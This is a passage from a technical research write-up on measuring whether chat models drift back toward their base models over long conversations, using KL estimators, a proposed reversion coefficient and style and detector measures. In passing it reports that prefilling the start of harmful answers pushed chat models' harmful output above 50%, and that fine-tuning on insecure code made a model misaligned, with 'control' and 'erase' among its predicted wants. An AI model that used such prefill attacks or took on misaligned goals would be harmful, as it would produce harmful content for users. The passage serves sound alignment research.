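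The two directions of KL divergence are probably the best main measures, with Jensen-Shannon divergence as a check. If KL(chat‖base) falls but Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't, the cause is likely a few extreme tokens, which are worth inspecting.

An average also doesn't show how concentrated the differences are. In *Sparse but Critical*, one form of reinforcement learning left Jensen-Shannon divergence near zero at more than 83% of positions in answers to math problems, and a more conservative form did so at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Replacing a small fraction of the reinforcement-trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. So a chat model could lose an important behavior while its average distance from the base model barely changed. This is a reason to report the full distribution of per-token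 values and to list the probe positions separately.

A large divergence can also be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the tokens where two models differed most and sampled continuations from there, but found nothing more interesting than simpler methods had. In one example, the models differed in whether they marked options with headings or bold text.

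### Estimating the distance

For KL(chat‖base) on new replies, the procedure has five steps:

1. After each context, sample several replies from the chat model at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. Other settings would sample from a different distribution than the one in the formula.
2. Run the transcript and reply once through each model. A single pass gives the next-token distribution at every position.
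3. At each position in the reply, compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary.
4. Average over positions, replies and probes, to get one number per conversation and context length.
5. Average over conversations, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations.

The last step matters because tokens in the same conversation share a topic, a style and a history. Twenty conversations with 10,000 scored tokens each are therefore much closer to 20 independent observations than to 200,000.

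The average in step 4 also depends on reply length. The two models tend to differ most near the start of a reply. Suppose they differ by 5 nats in total over the first ten tokens and agree after that. The average is then 0.05 nats per token for a 100-token reply and 0.10 for a 50-token reply. If replies got shorter during a conversation, the models would seem to move apart even though their predictions had not changed. Averaging over a fixed window, such as the first 20 tokens, avoids this.

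With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing the full distributions for a 50,000-token transcript in memory would take five billion numbers per model. The calculation uses only the distributions for the reply, so a 200-token reply would take about 20 million.

The chat template's control tokens need separate handling. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), which compares one model's predictions for the same text in different roles, removes such tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. That works in the middle of a reply, but at the end the comparison should keep the two models' stop tokens and match them to each other. Both models should also run on the same inference software, since *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) shows that changing the software can change a model's outputs.

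### Why the exact sum is less noisy

A method that takes less compute skips the sum in step 3 and records $\log(P_{\text{chat}}/P_{\text{base}})$ only for the token that the chat model wrote. The average over enough samples converges to the same answer, but single samples are noisy. In the three-token example, the recorded value is 1.95 in 70% of cases, −1.12 in 28% and −0.69 in 2%. The mean is 1.03, which the exact sum gives every time, but the standard deviation is 1.39. The estimate from a single sample is negative 30% of the time, although the true distance can't be negative.

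The exact version is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, a statistical method that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, which here is the reply up to the current position. This removes the variation that comes from sampling the next token. The estimate still varies between replies, because different openings lead to different contexts at later positions.

The exact sum takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the full distribution anyway before it can sample a token. Amini and colleagues tested both estimators on a version of GPT-2 they had trained to write positive film reviews, comparing it with the same model before that training. With 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts, both estimators gave an average divergence of 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for sampled log-ratios and 0.11 for the exact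 sum, so the exact sum needs roughly half as many replies for the same precision.

They also tested a correction that many reinforcement-learning libraries use to keep estimates positive. In its usual form, it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, partly because of numerical instability. KL code from these libraries may use this estimator, so it's worth checking before using the code in a drift study.

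Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that the exact method never has higher variance, even for complete texts. This is right for a single position, but there are exceptions for a sum over positions, because sampled log-ratios at different positions can cancel out. For example, a chat model might open with token A 73% of the time and token B 27% of the time, while the base model has these figures reversed. After A, both models stop. After B, the chat model always adds a token that has a 13.5% probability under the base model. The sampled log-ratios then add up to about 1 nat for either reply, so they have almost no variance. The exact sums are 0.46 nats for the reply that starts with A and 2.46 nats for the one that starts with B.

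Cancellation is unlikely to be this exact in real models, and the film-review experiment favored the exact sum. But partial cancellation is plausible in chat, where an assistant-style opener has a high log-ratio and the rest of the reply is then easy for the base model to predict. Since the sampled version takes almost no extra compute, it makes sense to compute both, check that their averages agree, and compare their spread on the data.

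### What counts as a large distance

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives some idea of typical values. Across 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, the median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text. The median was 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. At about four bytes per token of English, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token.

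The 66 pairs include many kinds of fine-tuning, so their typical gap is only a rough guide to chat models, but it can still expose mistakes. If a fresh chat model appears to be 10 nats per token from its base model on ordinary text, the likely cause is a wrong checkpoint, an unfamiliar template or a bug. The typical gap also helps show whether a change is large. A fall of 0.01 nats would be about 1% of it, however small the error bars.

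### A drift curve with a different reference

*Drift No More?*, by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, is the published study closest to this method. It tracks KL(test‖reference), with GPT-4.1 as the reference. In one task, models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user made conflicting requests, such as for a more conversational style or personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline.

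*Drift No More?* found that the divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing. It estimated that level by fitting a line to the change from one turn to the next, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$, and solving for the divergence at which the predicted change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the level was 20.4 without reminders of the original goal and 17.6 with them. Reminders also lowered the average divergence of all three models in the customer task by 6% to 12%.

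The absence of growth over eight turns is fairly convincing, but the evidence for plateaus is less convincing. For Llama 3.1 70B, reminders raised the estimated plateau from 14.8 to 15.7. The paper interprets a negative slope $b$ as a force that pulls the model back toward equilibrium, but independent random noise around a constant level would give a slope of −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for the 70B model and −1.43 for the 8B model. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44. Taken literally, that slope means each deviation from 17.6 is followed by one on the other side that is 1.44 times as large, so 17.6 would not be a stable level.

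It is also unclear what the numbers measure. A distribution's divergence from itself is zero, yet the fitted plateau for GPT-4.1 against the GPT-4.1 reference is 1.8. In the customer task, average KL was between 5.8 and 6.9, while Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 0.21 to 0.25, well below its maximum. This gap would arise if KL came mostly from a few tokens to which the reference gave almost no probability. For such tokens, the result depends largely on how very small or missing probabilities are handled.

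According to *Drift No More?*, the comparison uses full token-level distributions. This is hard to do with GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen also use different tokenizers, so a single token in one model may be three tokens in another. The paper's description of its metric gives no method for filling in the missing probabilities or matching the vocabularies.

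Mismatched tokenizers can cause large errors when comparing models' token probabilities. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) tested copying token log-probabilities from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to the same positions in Phi-4-mini-Instruct's tokenization of the text. The error was 95% to 105% of the average size of the log-probabilities, at every length from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Aligning the two tokenizations reduced it to hundredths of a percent. However, alignment recovers only the probability of the text that actually appeared, and an exact KL divergence also requires the probabilities of all the alternatives. When tokenizers differ, it is safer to compare the log-probabilities of whole texts, divided by their length in bytes. A chat model and its paired base model normally share a tokenizer, apart from control tokens, so the exact calculation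 is much easier for a reversion test than for the comparison with GPT-4.1.

*Drift No More?* measures distance from GPT-4.1, so it would not test reversion even if its measurements were perfect. A chat model could stay equally far from GPT-4.1 for a hundred turns while moving steadily toward its own base model.

### The state of direct evidence

No published study appears to plot the divergence between a chat model and its base model against conversation length. Existing studies either compare chat models with their base models or track chat models through long conversations.

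Among the comparisons with base models, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closest to finding reversion. It compared the probabilities that three models gave to harmful responses: a base model, its chat version, and the same chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code had made it misaligned. The misaligned model resembled the base model. When asked "What is one thing you want?", the original chat model concentrated its predictions on words such as "help", while the other two had more spread-out predictions that included "control" and "erase". The method is close to what a drift study needs, but the shift came from changed parameters rather than a longer context. The extra spread is also consistent with a general loss of confidence.

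Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, ran six base models and their post-trained versions on identical token histories and measured how far the prediction at each layer was from the same network's final prediction. The post-trained models' predictions approached their final form in later layers. When both versions processed the same replies, the difference between them in the late layers was 1.18 nats with the chat template and 0.55 without it. The template thus accounts for about half of the difference, which supports measuring reversion both with and without it. Zhou did not vary the length of the conversation. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and *LLM Probability Concentration* track base and aligned models as a text grows, but only within a single reply.

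Studies of long conversations use reference points other than the base model. Ding and colleagues compared each model with its own behavior after filler. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave models sarcastic or cold personas for 100 turns and measured their distance from each model's default style. *The Assistant Axis* followed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B through conversations in several domains and found that they drifted consistently in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. It measured internal activations along the Assistant direction, where a lower value means the model has become less Assistant-like but doesn't establish whether its predictions are closer to the base model's.

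*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) computes the KL divergence between a model's predictions with its full context and with a shortened one. Applied to a chat model, this method would show how much the conversation has changed the predictions, but again not in which direction.

Researchers can run the missing experiment with existing techniques by replaying recorded transcripts through Olmo 3 7B and its base model. This takes one pass per model for each context and reply.

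## Why the distance can shrink without reversion

If a chat model reverts to its base model during a long conversation, the distance between the two models' predictions should shrink. But the distance can also shrink because researchers measured it later in a reply, because the base model is imitating the assistant's style from the transcript, or because the chat model's predictions have become less certain overall. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from reversion by plotting distance against context length alone, but they can distinguish most of them by comparing both models in both a fresh and a long context.

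### Position in the reply

In 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The chat model wrote each reply by always taking its most probable token, and the base model scored the same text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's most probable, and 92.2% were among its top three. Tokens outside the top three were similarly rare in two other pairs of 7B models. They were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", and words that begin a refusal or a warning.

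The base and chat models differed most at the start of a reply. As the reply went on, KL divergence fell and the base model gave the chat model's token a higher probability, in places close to 1 by the end. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" gives the base model enough context about the kind of text to continue it fluently.

Safety training showed the same pattern. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the next-token predictions of Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with those of their base models on a jailbroken GPT-3.5's answers to 330 harmful requests. KL(chat‖base) was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Partway through a harmful answer, a chat model predicted the rest much as its base model did. When Qi and colleagues began the reply with more tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models'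 rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

This can mislead a drift study because the reply is part of the context. If a researcher treats one 4,000-token reply as a growing context and plots the distance at each position, the curve will probably fall even if conversation length has no effect. Scoring only the first 20 tokens of every reply avoids this problem, but newer results suggest that such a short window can miss a lot.

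*Sparse but Critical* found that the divergence between Qwen2.5-32B and its reinforcement-trained versions was high at the start of a reply, lower in the middle, and modestly higher again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. These are averages, and individual replies had spikes throughout. After supervised fine-tuning, the divergence stayed raised throughout the reply. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess harmful requests in their written reasoning. The divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low throughout responses to general prompts. The starting models had already had post-training, so this result covers one round of safety training, not the full gap between a chat model and its base.

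The shape of the curve therefore depends on how developers trained the model. It is safer to use the same fixed replies at every context length, plot distance against position separately for each length, and compare the curves at matching positions. Reversion should lower the curve where post-training had raised it.

### The base model learns from the transcript

In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by showing it fourteen sample conversations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* measured how much a base model gains from only three examples, which took up 1,011 tokens together with a short description of the assistant's role. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The Llama-2-7B base model's average rose from 2.90 to 4.33, compared with 4.47 for the chat model. The base model's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with three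 examples and reached 4.97 with eight.

These results probably overstate how close base models get to post-trained ones. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn tasks graded out of 10. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 on the first turn and 5.31 on the second. The post-trained version scored 8.27 and 7.73. Adding good examples helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

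The same paper tested which parts of the examples mattered. With no examples, the Llama base model scored 6.25 on the first turn. Showing it only the answers raised this to 6.83, while showing it only the questions lowered it to 4.48. Pairing the questions with answers to quite different kinds of question lowered it further, to 3.73. This suggests that the model learns mostly from the assistant's replies, and that their style matters a great deal. When the examples had two turns instead of one, the second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A long chat similarly contains many turns of replies in one consistent style, although nobody has selected them for quality.

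A few words are sometimes enough to make a base model's output resemble an aligned model's. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports an experiment in which a small chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied single words at points where a 70B base model was uncertain. A small number of these words narrowed the base model's output to the range typical of aligned models. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama 2 base model's replies to harmful requests with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

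The three-token example from the previous section shows how the distance can shrink when only the base model changes. In a fresh context, the chat model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to the assistant-style opener, 0.28 to the plain continuation and 0.02 to the garbage token. The base model assigns them 0.10, 0.86 and 0.04. Suppose a long transcript moves the base model's probabilities to 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 while the chat model's stay the same. KL(chat‖base) then falls from 1.03 to 0.02 nats, which would appear on the plot as almost complete convergence.

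The same problem affects *Drift No More?*, where a change in the divergence could come from the reference model as well as from the model under test.

### Flattening

A chat model that becomes less certain can also end up closer to its base. Suppose that, after a long conversation, the chat model's distribution is an even mixture of its old distribution and a uniform one. The three probabilities become 0.517, 0.307 and 0.177, and KL(chat‖base) falls from 1.03 to 0.79, even though the mixture doesn't use the base model's distribution. The distance shrinks because mixing takes probability from the opener, which was the main source of the distance. Reversing the KL divergence doesn't distinguish this from reversion, since KL(base‖chat) also falls, from 0.80 to 0.66.

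Flattening is easy to mistake for reversion because base models tend to give more varied answers than chat models. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten samples per question fell into 9.26 groups on average for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.58 for the chat version. *ERGO* (2025) describes a system that detects jumps in entropy between turns and treats them as a sign of confusion or drift. After a jump, it has the model rewrite the user's messages as one prompt and restarts from that prompt. This may be a reasonable way to repair a conversation, but reversion could also cause the jump in entropy.

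Long contexts do not automatically flatten predictions. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) tested models on books and scientific documents, with histories from sixteen tokens to about a hundred kilobytes of text. The models' uncertainty about the next token fell steadily, by 1.3 to 1.5 bits over that range. They also stayed well calibrated, since their surprisal was never more than 4% above what their own probabilities implied. These results may not carry over to chats, which are less orderly than books because they change topic and contain the model's own mistakes. But they suggest that if a chat model's predictions flatten, length alone is not the cause.

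### Comparing four distributions

To find out which model's predictions changed, researchers can ask both models the same probe question, once in a fresh context and once after the long transcript, and record the four resulting distributions. For positions beyond the first token, they should score the same reply text in all four runs.

The table gives the long-context predictions in four invented cases, in the order opener, plain continuation, garbage token. "Chat moved" is the KL divergence of the long-context chat model from the fresh one, and "base moved" is the same divergence for the base model. The last column is KL(chat‖base) after the long context. All three columns are in nats.

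| Case | Long-context chat | Long-context base | Chat moved | Base moved | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.86, 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Base learns the manner | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Chat flattens | 0.517, 0.307, 0.177 | 0.10, 0.86, 0.04 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Chat reverts halfway | 0.338, 0.626, 0.036 | 0.10, 0.86, 0.04 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.21 |

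The distance is smallest in the case where the chat model did not move, so the "chat moved" column is enough to rule out reversion there. The chat model moved by about the same amount in flattening and halfway reversion, so the test has to measure the direction of that movement to tell them apart.

### The reversion coefficient and the residual

One way to measure the direction of drift is to draw a path from the fresh chat model to the base model and find the point on it closest to the long-context chat model. The path can be the logit mixture from the calibration test, $P_\lambda \propto P_{\text{chat}}^{1-\lambda}\, P_{\text{base}}^{\lambda}$, where both models predict from the fresh context. It runs from the chat model at $\lambda = 0$ to the base model at $\lambda = 1$.

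If $Q$ is the chat model's distribution after the long conversation, the reversion coefficient is the value of $\lambda$ that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\lambda)$. The residual is the divergence at that minimum. Both measures are proposals, and no published study appears to have applied them to long conversations.

There are two reasons to choose this path. First, Liu and colleagues showed that its points approximate models with weaker post-training, which is roughly what a partly reverted model should look like. (Their λ is reversed, with 1 for the aligned model.) Second, *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proves that a mixture of this kind minimizes a weighted sum of the KL divergences to its two endpoints, which here are the chat model and the base model.

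The fit is easy to compute. Let $s(x) = \ln\big(P_{\text{base}}(x)/P_{\text{chat}}(x)\big)$, which is positive for tokens that the base model favors. Setting the derivative of the divergence to zero gives

$$\sum_x P_\lambda(x)\, s(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\, s(x)$$

At the best $\lambda$, the average of $s$ at that point on the path equals its average under the long-context chat model. Moving along the path toward the base model always raises the average, so at most one $\lambda$ satisfies this condition.

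In the three-token example, $s$ is −1.95 for the opener, 1.12 for the plain continuation and 0.69 for the garbage token. Its average is −1.03 under the fresh chat model and 0.80 under the base model. The chat model that reverted halfway has an average of 0.07, which matches the path at $\lambda = 0.5$. It lies exactly on the path, so the residual is 0.

For the flattened chat model, the average is −0.54, which the path reaches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.23. But the distribution at that point is 0.537, 0.434 and 0.028, so the garbage token has a probability of about 3%, compared with 18% in the flattened model. The residual is about 0.20 nats. The coefficient and the residual should always be reported together, because a coefficient of 0.23 on its own would look like partial reversion.

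A residual of 0.20 needs a scale, and there is a natural one. When $\lambda$ is the best fit,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_{\text{chat}}) = \mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda \,\|\, P_{\text{chat}}) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\lambda)$$

The left side is how far the chat model has moved in total. The first term on the right is the part explained by movement along the path, and the second is the residual. For the flattened model, this is 0.26 = 0.06 + 0.20, so the residual is about 77% of the total. For the model that reverted halfway, it is 0%.

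The fit should allow values of $\lambda$ below 0 and above 1. A negative value would mean that the conversation had moved the chat model further from its base, perhaps into an exaggerated version of the Assistant. Liu and colleagues produced a similar effect by raising the weight on the aligned model to 10, which corresponds to $\lambda = -9$ here. The model's warning against making a fake credit card became sterner, and its text started to lose coherence.

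A large residual shows that something other than reversion happened, but it doesn't identify the cause. To test for flattening, researchers can fit an alternative path by replacing the base model in the formula with a uniform distribution. The path then simplifies to $P_{\text{chat}}^{1-\lambda}$, rescaled, which is the fresh chat model sampled at temperature $1/(1-\lambda)$. In the example, the flattened model is 0.007 nats from this path and 0.20 nats from the path to the base. The model that reverted halfway is 0.16 nats from the flattening path and zero from the path to the base. Real damage is unlikely to spread probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, so researchers still need the noisy copies from the calibration test as a check.

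### Where the fit fails

The coefficient means little on probes where the two fresh models agree. If $s(x)$ is close to zero for every token, moving along the path hardly changes the distribution, and a tiny fluctuation in the chat model can give almost any value of $\lambda$. Fitting a single $\lambda$ to a group of probes, by minimizing the sum of their divergences, is therefore better than averaging separate coefficients, because probes on which the models agree then have almost no influence. The groups should be fairly uniform, though. If refusals had weakened a lot but style had not changed, one coefficient for both would fit badly, and the residual would grow even though every change was toward the base model.

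Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, offer a quick way to find positions where the base and chat models differ, which is to look for a low probability on the base model's top token. They studied three pairs of models and called a position alignment-related if the chat model's top token was outside the base model's top three. For Llama-2-70B on math problems, the models disagreed over 90% of the time when the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1. Only 11% of all positions fell below a cutoff of 0.5, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related positions.

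This filter has a drawback for a reversion test because it selects positions where the base model's predictions are uncertain, and there, moving toward the base looks a lot like flattening. The most informative positions are those where both models are confident and disagree, because reversion would concentrate probability on the base model's token, while flattening would spread it around. Such positions exist in *Sparse but Critical*, where the less restricted of the two reinforcement-learning methods overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. They may be scarcer in models with only supervised fine-tuning, where the changes fell more often on uncertain predictions.

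Fitting the coefficient only at the positions with the largest divergence isn't safe either. If those positions reflect formatting differences like those in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the coefficient would only track formatting habits.

If a probe has two permitted answers and researchers keep only the probabilities of those answers and rescale them, every possible distribution lies on the path, so the residual is always zero. In the coin-flip probe, the chat model strongly favored heads and the base model was near an even split, so a chat model that had become confused and drifted toward 50% would get a coefficient near 1 and a perfect fit. Keeping the full vocabulary, or at least a third category for all other tokens, makes some kinds of damage visible, but it wouldn't help with a model that confused only the two answers. This is a reason not to rely on probes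 where the base model is evenly split.

The value of $\lambda$ also depends on how the model reverts. If the chat model became an even average of the two models' probabilities, instead of their logits, the three-token example would give a $\lambda$ of 0.41 with a residual of only 0.0002. If there are two possible answers, and the chat model gives them 98% and 2% while the base model gives them 50% each, the same even average gives a $\lambda$ of 0.73. So a $\lambda$ of 0.4 shows movement toward the base model, but not necessarily 40% of the way. Researchers can also fit a path of averaged probabilities and report both values.

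### When the base model has moved too

The fits so far use the base model's predictions in a fresh context. This keeps the endpoint fixed, so changes in the base model's predictions as it learns from the transcript can't create a false signal. In the case where only the base model's predictions changed, the coefficient and the residual are both correctly zero.

But reversion means moving toward what the base model predicts for the same transcript. If the base model's predictions have changed as the context grew, the fit uses the wrong endpoint. Researchers should therefore repeat the fit with the long-context base model as the endpoint.

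The second fit can also mislead if its path is very short. Suppose the base model has moved to 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 as before, and the chat model has moved slightly, to 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. With the fresh base model as the endpoint, $\lambda$ is 0.06. With the long-context base model, it is 0.41. The chat model's opener lost the same four percentage points in both fits, but the second path is only 0.02 nats long. A report of "41% reversion" would be technically correct but quite misleading, so the path length should appear next to the coefficient.

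Ordinary use of context can also look like reversion in the second fit. If both models named Python as their favorite language after a long session in Python, $\lambda$ would be close to 1, although each may just be responding to the transcript. Running the probes after an unrelated conversation helps distinguish the two, because a shared answer that comes from the transcript should change with the topic.

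The two fits are easiest to interpret on probes where the transcript has hardly changed the base model's answer and that answer still differs clearly from the fresh chat model's. The two paths are then nearly the same, and so are their coefficients. Researchers can find these probes using the fresh chat model and the two base-model runs before they look at the chat model's long-context predictions, so they can't select probes for showing the drift they expect. Some transcripts may leave no such probes because the base model has learned to answer all of them like the Assistant, and those transcripts cannot test the hypothesis.

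## Signs in writing style and refusals

Post-training changes how a model writes and which requests it refuses. Reversion should weaken both changes, and people can check for this by reading the model's replies. However, a chat model may also write less like an assistant because it is copying the user, or refuse less often because it no longer interprets the request correctly.

### Overlap with human text

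Base models write more like the human text in their training data than chat models do. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their chat versions continue the openings of human-written texts, 100 from each of five genres. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length.

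One of their measures is overlap density. For a text of $N$ words, let $\ell_i$ be the length in words of the longest passage that starts at word $i$ and also appears verbatim in a large corpus of human writing. The overlap density is the average over all positions:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

If the longest matches in a five-word text are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 words long, the density is 2. The corpus held about 600 billion tokens of papers, books, news, Reddit threads and web pages, mostly from before 2023, when chatbots had written little of the text online.

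| Genre | Human | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

Human texts had the highest density in every genre and chat models the lowest, although base and chat models were close on opinion pieces. The share of words inside matching passages of at least ten words followed the same order. In fiction, this share was 68% for human texts, 26% for base models and 12% for chat models.

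The human scores are probably inflated, because the corpus includes some of the collections the human texts came from. In any case, a test for reversion should compare the chat model with its base model, not with people.

A long quotation can inflate overlap density. A matching passage of $k$ words adds at least $k + (k-1) + \dots + 1$ to the sum, so its effect grows roughly with the square of its length. In a 250-word news story by a chat model, one 40-word quotation would raise the density by about 2.4, the whole gap between chat and base models in that genre. Researchers should read the longest matches and remove any that the model copied from the conversation.

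### AI-text detectors

Anand and colleagues also ran the texts through detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. These two were the most accurate of the seven detectors at telling chat models' texts from human ones. The researchers had filtered out broken base-model texts, so garbled output alone doesn't explain the base models' low rates.

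Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, independently found the same pattern. They had models continue single sentences and averaged each detector's probability that the text was human-written. When the starting sentences were human-written, the Llama 3 8B base model's text averaged 96.7% on GPTZero and 98.8% on Pangram, compared with 30.3% and 17.1% for the chat version. The gaps were similar for Qwen3 8B and when the starting sentences were AI-written.

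These detectors therefore respond mainly to the style that post-training adds, so they are useful for testing reversion. If Pangram scored a chat model's texts as increasingly human over the course of a conversation, that would be a sign of reversion, though there are several complications.

One complication is that Anand and colleagues gave base models plain text to continue, but gave chat models a request in their own chat template. When they gave both models the same plain text in a check on three pairs, detectors still flagged the chat model more often, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The smaller gaps for Llama and Qwen fit the idea that chat models already write somewhat like base models when given plain text, but they may partly reflect the noticeably lower quality of the chat models' writing in that format.

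Also, the 9.2% figure comes from base models continuing human documents. A base model continuing a long chat mostly has an assistant's replies to imitate, so it may well write text that detectors flag. Researchers need to measure how often detectors flag its continuation of the same transcript.

A third complication is that the rates for chat models are close to the maximum. Pangram flagged between 95.6% and 100% of texts from each of the 11 chat models that Anand and colleagues tested, including the final chat version of Olmo 3 7B. A model could drift some way before any of its texts crossed the threshold, so it is better to record the detector's continuous score. Texts from the logit mixtures in the calibration test would show how the score changes as the base model's weight increases. If the score barely changed until that weight reached 60%, for example, the detector would be no use for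 finding weak reversion.

Detector accuracy also depends on genre. Pangram was about 98% accurate overall, but only 60% accurate on scientific abstracts. Anand and colleagues did not test dialogue or code, so a drift study should either ask the model for essays, stories or news, or first check the detector on fresh chat replies.

### The branching factor

Base models also choose among more options as they write. The branching factor in *LLM Probability Concentration* measures this as the effective number of plausible next tokens. If $H$ is the total entropy, in nats, of an output of $N$ tokens, the branching factor is

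$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A model has a branching factor of 4 if it always splits probability evenly among four tokens, and 1 if it always puts all the probability on one token.

Chat models usually had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The difference was largest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could be 12 in the base model and 1.2 in the chat model, so a chat model often has only one realistic way to begin. Of the families tested, OLMo 2 had the smallest overall gap. It is a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models that suit a reversion test, so it is worth measuring the gap in Olmo 3 before relying on branching factor.

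Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both contribute to the gap, but their relative effect differs between models. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for story writing by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The intermediate checkpoints are therefore useful reference points for this measure too.

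The branching factor usually shrinks as an output gets longer, in both base and chat models. This happens even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so the cause seems to be that the model's own words increasingly determine what comes next. Surprising input raises the branching factor again. In one test, a model working on a task was told either that progress was normal or that some event had ruined part of the plan. The news of a setback raised the branching factor, most of all in models with less post-training.

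In a conversation, the assistant's earlier replies may lower the branching factor of its next reply, while each new user message may raise it. A change in the branching factor over fifty turns could therefore come from the mix of text in the context. Filler made of random words is a poor control because random tokens also raise the branching factor.

As with KL divergence, changes in reply length can shift the average, so comparisons should use the same token positions in every condition.

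The branching factor is also a poor measure of how far a model has reverted. In the three-token example from the previous sections, it is 1.98 for the fresh chat model and 1.63 for the base model, so the base model has fewer options, which is unusual. The chat model that reverted halfway has a branching factor of 2.18, higher than either, because it gives substantial probability to both models' preferred openings. The flattened chat model's is 2.75. A rise could therefore come from reversion or flattening, though a value far above the base model's would be hard to explain by reversion alone.

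Llama 3 70B and its chat version had nearly the same branching factors, 1.31 and 1.28, on science questions with worked examples in the prompt at temperature 0.6. Open-ended prompts at temperature 1 leave more room for a difference. The estimate tends to rise with the number of sampled replies, so every condition needs the same number. A study that already computes KL divergence over the full vocabulary can calculate the entropy from the same probabilities with almost no extra computation.

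### A procedure for style

Combining these measures into a test for drift could work as follows:

1. After a fresh context, a filler context and the real conversation, ask both models to continue the same human-written openings. The openings should date from before 2023.
2. Cut all continuations to the same length, preferably at least 250 words, the recommended minimum for commercial detectors. Record how many were too short to use.
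3. Apply the same filter for broken text to every condition, using a judge that does not know which condition a text came from. Record how many texts it removes.
4. Measure overlap density, the scores of two accurate detectors, and the branching factor.
5. Compare the chat model after the real conversation with the chat model after filler of the same length, and with the base model after the same real conversation.

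Matching text lengths is standard practice in research on detectors. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) matched the lengths of human and AI texts so that detectors could not use length as a clue. But discarding texts of the wrong length can hide drift. If a conversation makes a model write very short pieces, the few long ones may be the least affected, so the results should include the number of discarded texts.

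The same applies to the filter for broken text. Anand and colleagues filtered only the base models' texts, which was reasonable because they wanted to compare competent texts fairly. In a drift study, filtering only the base model's texts would leave the chat model's broken texts in the comparison, where they might be mistaken for base-like writing. If the filter removed 2% of texts after filler but 30% after the real conversation, that difference would itself be strong evidence of degradation.

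In an invented example, Pangram flags 96% of the chat model's texts after filler, 80% after the real conversation, and 20% of the base model's texts after the same conversation. The conversation has closed 16 points of a 76-point gap, or about 21%. The share of flagged texts may change slowly at first and quickly later, so this percentage isn't an estimate of the reversion coefficient.

### What else makes text look base-like

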